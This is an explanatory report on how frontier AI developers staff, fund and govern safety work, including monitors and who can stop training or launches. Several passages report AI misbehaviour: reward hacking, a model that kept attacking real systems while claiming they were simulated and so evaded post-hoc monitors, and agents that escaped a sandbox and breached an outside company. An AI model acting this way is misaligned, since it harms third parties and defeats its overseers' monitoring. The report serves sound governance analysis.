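*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve included Microsoft, which was not among the nine companies in the index. One criterion was an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to oversee risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and the median company scored zero. Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the company's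 safety policy.

Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, in which employees outside a team check whether it has followed the rules. Stelling and colleagues argue that in other dangerous industries these arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They scored the companies' written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague framework would score poorly. Several companies have revised their frameworks since then.

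### Chinese developers

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff. They work on the safety of current products, including preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers and controlling the service while it runs. The institute also asked about longer-term research, but Z.ai did not mention any in its answer. Z.ai had not published a safety framework, although the experts credited it with building some safety research into its products and being more open than other Chinese companies.

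At Alibaba Cloud, a team attached to the Qwen models handles model-level safety, and the company's security team adds a second layer. This could give the company two chances to catch a fault, but the index does not establish what happens if the teams disagree. Alibaba and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had not published frameworks either, and the experts thought both companies' ratings, like Z.ai's, largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

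### What the staffing and computing figures can tell us

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, gives the most precise public figure on safety resources outside OpenAI. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

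Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true safety share may be higher, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, if safety work uses 6 out of 100 units of computing power and the company then starts a training run that needs another 50, the safety share falls to 4% even though the company hasn't cut any safety experiments.

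For similar reasons, Anthropic's 6% is not comparable with the 20% that OpenAI promised for superintelligence alignment in 2023. OpenAI promised a share of a fixed stock of chips over four years, whereas Anthropic measured its actual use in one week, and only for research and development. That week also came before most of the changes Anthropic made after the July incidents.

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its share sale, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that it needs a continuous series of new models to remain competitive. So even at a company with many safety teams, someone has to decide how to divide these resources, and the company always has a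 commercial reason to build the next model.

Staff numbers are no easier to compare. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's review of the prospectus. The share who work on safety can't be estimated from the Anthropic Institute's 30 people, equal to about half a percent of that total, because the figure is from March, includes economists and leaves out Alignment, Interpretability, Safeguards and Security. In November Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

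Software also does much of the checking. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitor screened every action before it happened. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the 50 or so most urgent went to a human. A small team can supervise a very large amount of work this way if the monitors are reliable. When Anthropic tested new after-the-fact monitors on its earlier incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the systems it was attacking as simulated. The monitors that block actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably.

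## Do capability and safety staff judge risk and success differently?

Capability staff usually find out quickly whether they have succeeded. Anyone in the company can check whether the new model beats the last one on a benchmark (a standard test of ability), costs less to run, or is ready by the launch date. Success is harder to measure for safety staff, who have to find risks, test protections and prevent incidents. A manager can count the risks found and the tests completed, but not the incidents prevented. Even for risks and tests, it is hard to know what a good count would be. A team that reports twelve faults may be very thorough, or it may have a very faulty model.

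### Why a safety success is hard to see

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL after seeing signs of reward hacking. It could calculate the time and compute it lost, but nobody will ever observe the benefit, which was avoiding whatever harm the model would have done if the company had kept that training.

Anthropic has the same problem with its checks on RL environments as a whole. In August, it wrote that it suspected these checks had prevented more severe incidents. To get better evidence, it had to build the kind of model it was trying to avoid, by training one in 80 environments that allowed cheating. The model misbehaved more in the simulations after that training than before it, which is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how much the checks achieved, because an ordinary training run would mix faulty environments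 with many sound ones, and nobody knows how many faulty ones would have got through without the checks.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, expresses the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. At 1% a month, the hazards add up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of such a loss within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. In these terms, a safety team's output would be the amount by which it lowers the monthly hazard, but nobody has measured how much safety research lowers it.

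Suppose a safety team halved the monthly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The risk over a year would fall from about 11% to about 6%, which would be a major achievement. But the company's leaders would probably see no difference, because a year without a catastrophe was the most likely outcome either way. If the safety team and a training team both asked for more chips, only the training team could show a measured improvement.

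### "No danger shown" and "danger ruled out"

Because safety evidence is often thin, a verdict can depend on who has to prove what. Suppose testers run a model 100 times in a simulated company network and it never attacks anything. They have found no evidence of danger, but a model that attacks in 3% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 100. A model that attacks in 1% of runs would get through more than a third of the time, and it would attack about ten times in 1,000 jobs. The testers are also assuming that real work resembles the test, an assumption that did not hold for Anthropic's audits before the July incidents.

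Anthropic's search for such incidents shows how much work it can take to move from one kind of verdict to the other. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents. This search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no further case of similar severity. This makes a fifth serious incident much less likely than it seemed in July, although the conclusion depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

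Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

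*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who claims a system is safe should also say what would show it to be unsafe. According to the paper, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Unexplained traffic would not stop a company that requires proof of danger before it stops, but a company that continues only once danger has been ruled out would wait for an explanation. OpenAI came closer to this stricter approach in August, when it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability.

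The stricter approach also has a problem. No set of tests can rule out every danger, and a company that waited for certainty would never release anything, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Whether to stop a training run depends on what stopping would cost and what it would prevent. Suppose, hypothetically, that stopping a run would cost C = 50 and a disaster would cause a loss of L = 10,000, both in millions of dollars. If the run continues, it will cause the disaster with probability p. Stopping would remove only a share e = 0.5 of this risk, because the same fault might return in a later run.

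On average, then, a stop prevents a loss of e × p × L. It is worth its cost if that is greater than C, which means that the developer should stop if

p > C / (eL)

With these numbers, the threshold is 50 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1%. Suppose only 1,000 of the loss would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the other 9,000 on everyone else. If the company counts only its own loss, the threshold rises to 10%.

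Suppose everyone in the company accepts the same test results and agrees that p is 3%. Stopping would cost 50. Someone who counts the whole loss wants to stop, because that would prevent an expected loss of 150. Someone who counts only the company's loss wants to continue, because stopping would prevent an expected loss of only 15. The table gives two more ways people who agree on p can disagree about stopping.

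| What the decision-maker assumes | C | L | e | Stop if p is above | Verdict at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses count | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1% | Stop |
| Only the company's losses count | 50 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10% | Continue |
| Everyone's losses count, but a rival would soon take the same risk | 50 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5% | Continue |
| Everyone's losses count, but a stop would cost the company its lead | 200 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4% | Continue |

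So someone who wants to continue may care about the public as much as someone who wants to stop. They may think a stop would achieve less or have greater drawbacks.

The burden of proof matters here too, because p is rarely known this precisely. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the tests show only that p is between 0.5% and 3%. A company that requires proof of danger before stopping will continue, while one that requires danger to be ruled out before continuing will stop.

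The formula leaves out what a developer can learn during a stop, which may justify stopping even when C looks too high. Nobody has a reliable figure for L when it could include large-scale loss of life. But the formula does help show where people disagree. A manager whose main target is a launch date will feel all of C and, if the harm falls mostly on outsiders, very little of L. A safety researcher who doesn't have to finish the model may underestimate C for a similar reason.

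### The dismissed flags at Anthropic

Anthropic's RL environments are the best-documented case of work being produced faster than it was checked. The company flagged over 10% of its environments during the April freeze. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

If such a reviewer wrongly upholds a flag, a colleague loses a training environment that worked and may complain the same day. If they wrongly dismiss one, the model gets a little more practice at cheating. The effect may appear months later, mixed with the effects of many other environments, and nobody is likely to trace it to that decision. A reviewer with a long queue could therefore drift towards dismissing flags even if they care a great deal about safety.

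This is only one possible explanation. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why they dismissed them. If most flags were false alarms, reviewers may have learned to distrust them. The 10% also includes tasks that were broken, so it doesn't measure how many environments were dangerous. And since we don't know whether the reviewers belonged to capability or safety teams, the case can't show that the two groups judge risk differently. It does show that a safety check can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, if the work to be checked grows faster than the number of people checking it.

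### What surveys of researchers show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct comparison of safety researchers with others. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The table gives their average answers to six of his statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

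| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
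| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophes than the other two groups. But people in industry disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, which is evidence against the idea that engineers see it as an obstacle. The gap in concern also seems to come partly from different expectations about the technology. Safety researchers were more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, and people who don't expect AGI to be built have less reason to worry about it. Capability staff at a frontier developer probably expect more from existing methods than most of Field's industry group did, so they may not share that group's views on risk.

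These averages come from very few people. All nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. With seven respondents, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move the average by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers also came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's study.

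AI Impacts, a research group, runs a much larger survey. Its latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had usable responses from 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace.

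AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten of those invited responded. It thinks staff at frontier developers were probably under-represented because these companies now publish less at those venues. The published results also don't separate capability from safety researchers, so they describe the wider field in which both groups trained, not either group in particular.

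The wording of a question also matters a great deal. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey's averages are too high. In another survey, researchers asked more than 3,700 of their colleagues the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and the share was similar in universities and industry. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10%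 and still spend more time worrying about surveillance or fake news.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier AI Impacts survey, which asked which pace would make people most optimistic. A person could be most optimistic about a slower pace without wanting anyone to impose it.

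### Risk estimates from inside the companies

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had just resigned from the company.

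Hubinger also said that the risk from existing models was low, MyJoyOnline reported. He was worried about AI that can improve itself, which he thought might arrive soon. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, would be just under 0.1% a month, but Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from later systems. So we can't use his estimate directly as p in a decision about one training run. Two people could accept it and still disagree about whether to stop a particular run this month.

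Other estimates are similar in size but are often for different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That could include outcomes that most people survive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

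None of these people calculated their estimate from a record of past cases, because there isn't one. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. The estimates suggest that some well-informed people take the danger very seriously, but they are too rough to show whether, say, Nanda is more worried than Hubinger.

### Are there really two camps?

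Safety and capability staff could differ in their views of AI risk for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how carefully they judge it. A difference between the groups wouldn't by itself show that safety staff fear AI and capability staff don't.

Someone who already worries about AI is more likely to apply for a safety job, so a safety team could be more worried than its colleagues from the day it forms. This kind of selection can have a large effect. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The organisers changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but much of the difference probably came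 from who chose to attend. Selection also continues after hiring. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

Incentives can also shape what people say. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going through. Few employees qualify, because a launch can raise the value of everyone's shares, including safety staff's. When Palisade asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. There can be incentives to emphasise the danger, too. Critics told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate it to raise their valuations and attract rules that would favour them. A safety team that reports an alarming result may also find it easier to get more staff.

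It is harder to test whether differences in information explain the disagreement. In Field's survey, only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research, but people who already worry about AI may also read more about how to control it. To compare arguments for AI safety, he also gave each respondent one of four texts at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. That counts somewhat against the information explanation, although a few minutes of reading gives people far less information than months of watching a model misbehave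 in tests. Both sides lack some information, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Statements by capability researchers are the strongest evidence that staff do not split into two camps over risk. Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter in summer 2026 calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. That is one person's impression, but if he is right, the people with the most power over training runs are among the most worried.

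Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, better evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI but do much less at Anthropic, where people already accept that the danger is real and continue because they think a rival would take the same risk. Irving disputes that reasoning because he thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and that any of them could stop on its own.

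## Who has the authority to stop work?

At a frontier developer, the person who finds a danger rarely decides what to do about it. Some staff supply evidence, others recommend a course of action, and an executive usually makes the decision. Directors may hear about it later and have the power to reverse it. The chief executive makes the final internal decision on a launch at OpenAI, while the chief executive and one colleague make it at Anthropic. Whoever is on call at OpenAI can order a stop to a single job on the company's computers.

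### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most detailed public account of who decides at the company. Suppose OpenAI wants to release M, the imaginary model from the first section. Staff run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might make those results misleading. They send the report to the SAG, which can conclude that M has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is a slower investigation, which might involve human experts attacking the model or outside laboratories running biological studies.

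If M has crossed a threshold, staff must also give the SAG a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways M could cause severe harm and the protections against each, and assess how well those protections work and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After reviewing the report, the SAG can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about the protections, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

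The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to launch M and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without waiting for the SAG's advice, because the framework rules out a "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chief executive who dislikes the SAG's advice can therefore overrule it and appoint different members when their terms end.

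An executive who launched M against the SAG's advice would find it hard to hide that from colleagues, though. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The SAG has the final say on the threat models behind the tests and on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a great deal, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It covers a model still in training only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI wrote the procedure mainly for launches and gives much less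 guidance on who can stop a training run. In an emergency, the SAG can review a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board, which sits above the chief executive, has a Safety and Security Committee. The company created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive it was meant to oversee. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release over safety concerns. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model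 releases.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. The committee's own powers probably go further. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, who had reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, announced that the committee could itself require protections, up to halting a release, even if the company's thresholds would allow the release. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

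The committee has these powers on paper, but it can use them only if it learns of a problem in time. Capabilities Reports go to the SAG, and the framework entitles the committee only to "visibility into processes" and whatever reports it asks for. If leadership approved M on a Tuesday for release on Thursday, a committee that had not followed the tests would have two days to find out what was wrong and intervene.

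### What OpenAI's newer documents change

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new framework did not change the launch procedure and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

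The new framework does involve a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee those models' risks for EU purposes but have no stated power to reverse a launch. The SAG, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer and several other executives can propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors see important changes "for oversight", which is a weaker role than approving them.

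In August, OpenAI told reporters that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule would fill the largest gap in the 2025 procedure, which mostly does not cover training.

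OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the fullest recent description. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. That is a clear improvement on a procedure aimed mainly at launches. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under the 2025 framework the SAG reviews every launch the framework covers. The looser wording may just reflect the informal style of a blog post, or it could mean that some models will move from research to internal use without SAG review.

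### The 30-minute rule

A board committee can review a launch planned weeks in advance, but it is too slow to stop a model that is already attacking someone else's servers. For such emergencies, OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that lets staff act without asking an executive.

At OpenAI, small automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These examine what the model did, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within another 30 minutes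 that the alert is false.

Even if everyone follows the rules, a monitor might pick up something at 2:00, the page might arrive at 2:30, and the pause might not come until 3:00. Software can try thousands of actions in that hour. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the job running, whereas someone who wants to delay a launch usually has to persuade an executive that the danger is serious.

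The paged staff include researchers, some of whom may want the run to finish. OpenAI didn't explain what should happen if the researchers are convinced that an alarm is false but the security team isn't. The word "conclusively" suggests that one team's reasonable doubt is enough to pause. But OpenAI wrote only that it expects the teams to pause. It also described the arrangement as its current implementation, which it could presumably change without revising either framework.

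OpenAI requires the monitoring behind the rule only for RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and, since 7 August, for any other tool use by Astra. The paged teams can pause the activity that set off the alarm, which is a much narrower power than cancelling a model.

There is some evidence that the monitors are fast enough. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. If staff had then taken their full half hour, they would still have stopped the agents with more than a day to spare. However,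 OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what the attack looked like. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training got onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has since made some stops faster and automated others. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff also have a system called Control Room, which OpenAI announced on its *Safety* news page on 9 November. It can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI built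 Control Room into the infrastructure that runs the models, so a stop doesn't depend on each research job having its own working off switch.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic has no close equivalent of the SAG. Its procedure revolves around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each covers all the models it has released, plus any internal models that pose significant further risks. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April, sets out the steps:

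1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. Together they decide whether the assessment is good enough, and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

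The third step protects dissent to some extent, because the decision-makers receive the criticism as well as the finished report. The directors and trustees also receive both, but only after the decision.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it wants to release a model between reports, the key decision-maker is the RSO, whose duties include approving relevant development and release decisions. If the model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must also publish an account of how it changes the analysis. For an internal model that poses significant new risks, Anthropic must do this within 30 days of recognising those risks. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable, which is useful for learning but comes too late to prevent them.

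The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers' models already create. Suppose Anthropic's experts think M would create a 1% chance of a catastrophe, but that keeping M back would lower the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points because rivals' models make much the same catastrophe possible. The chief executive and the RSO can approve the report themselves if Anthropic thinks M's benefits justify the full 1% risk, but not if its case depends mainly on the 0.1-point figure.

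Stricter treatment is justified here because every developer can make this argument by pointing at the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role" in a decision. It would probably be the chief executive and the RSO, who would lose their sole control if they decided that it did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its protections if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but it doesn't need the board's approval.

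Anthropic has revised its policy twice since version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Only version 3.2, from 29 April, concerns who holds power. It strengthened the LTBT's role in outside reviews. Version 3.3, from 26 May, changed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the rules for updates between Risk Reports, and some terminology. It was still the newest version at the start of July.

### If Anthropic's chief executive and RSO disagree

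The policy gives the decision to two people and has no rule for breaking a tie. The most natural reading is that both must approve, which would give each a veto. The RSO's separate duty to approve development and release decisions supports this reading. The RSO also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, which might include this one.

The case against an RSO veto rests on the positions of the RSO and the chief executive within the company. The RSO is a "designated member of staff", and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss them. If the chief executive can, a determined RSO might be dismissed even after winning the argument. The RSO also need not be a full-time risk manager. When Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan in October 2024, he was already its chief science officer and one of its founders. A founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but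 a chief science officer also has a stake in the company's research.

If the two deadlocked over releasing M, it would presumably stay unreleased until they agreed, but a disputed training run already in progress might continue because nobody would have ordered it to stop. Either of them could take the dispute to the board, but the policy doesn't require it, and the board is normally notified only after the two have approved a report. Adding a sentence to the policy that sends such disputes to the board and the LTBT would easily close this gap.

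### How much power does the Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

People disagree about whether the LTBT could restrain Anthropic. Its most important power, electing company directors, lies outside the scaling policy. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the directors over time, but it also described a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might therefore be powerless, and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic considered the arrangement an experiment that needed some way to correct mistakes.

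Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Since version 3.2, it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and expect regular briefings. These powers make it harder for management to control what the trustees know. Ordinarily, though, the LTBT hears about a decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it, and has no stated power to reverse it.

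The LTBT's power to block may also be less secure than it looks. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the LTBT. On this wording, the board could remove the trustees' right to approve Risk Reports even if they objected. Trustees who had chosen most of the directors could probably prevent that, which is why the dispute over board seats matters.

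Outside reviews are also slow. Under version 3.1, reviewers can receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism might arrive more than a month after the trustees first saw the report. Replacing directors, so that the new board could replace the chief executive, would probably take even longer. The LTBT seems much better able to change Anthropic's direction over a year than to stop a particular training run within a week.

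### Decision rights at other developers

In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also gave the decision to senior people inside the company. If a model had reached one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, a corporate governance body had to judge its safety case adequate before general release. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more protections. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so details may have changed. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no clear procedure for xAI.

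| Developer | Supplies evidence | Recommends | Decides | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test models and safeguards | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee reviews; board can reverse |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | No standing body | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT hear afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
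| Google DeepMind | Safety teams | Internal councils | A corporate governance body | Unclear whether any body can halt a launch against executives' wishes |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Staff who test models | Staff, in a written case for release | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Board, in general terms |
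| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No clear procedure | Unclear |

None of these procedures gives a safety team a veto over a launch. Anthropic's comes closest, if the RSO's approval really is required, but the RSO is one senior officer whom the safety teams don't choose.

### How a study graded the written rules

Stelling and colleagues, whose scores for risk officers and internal audit were cited earlier, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. For each score, they gave supporting quotations and suggested improvements. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%.

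The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (protections) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

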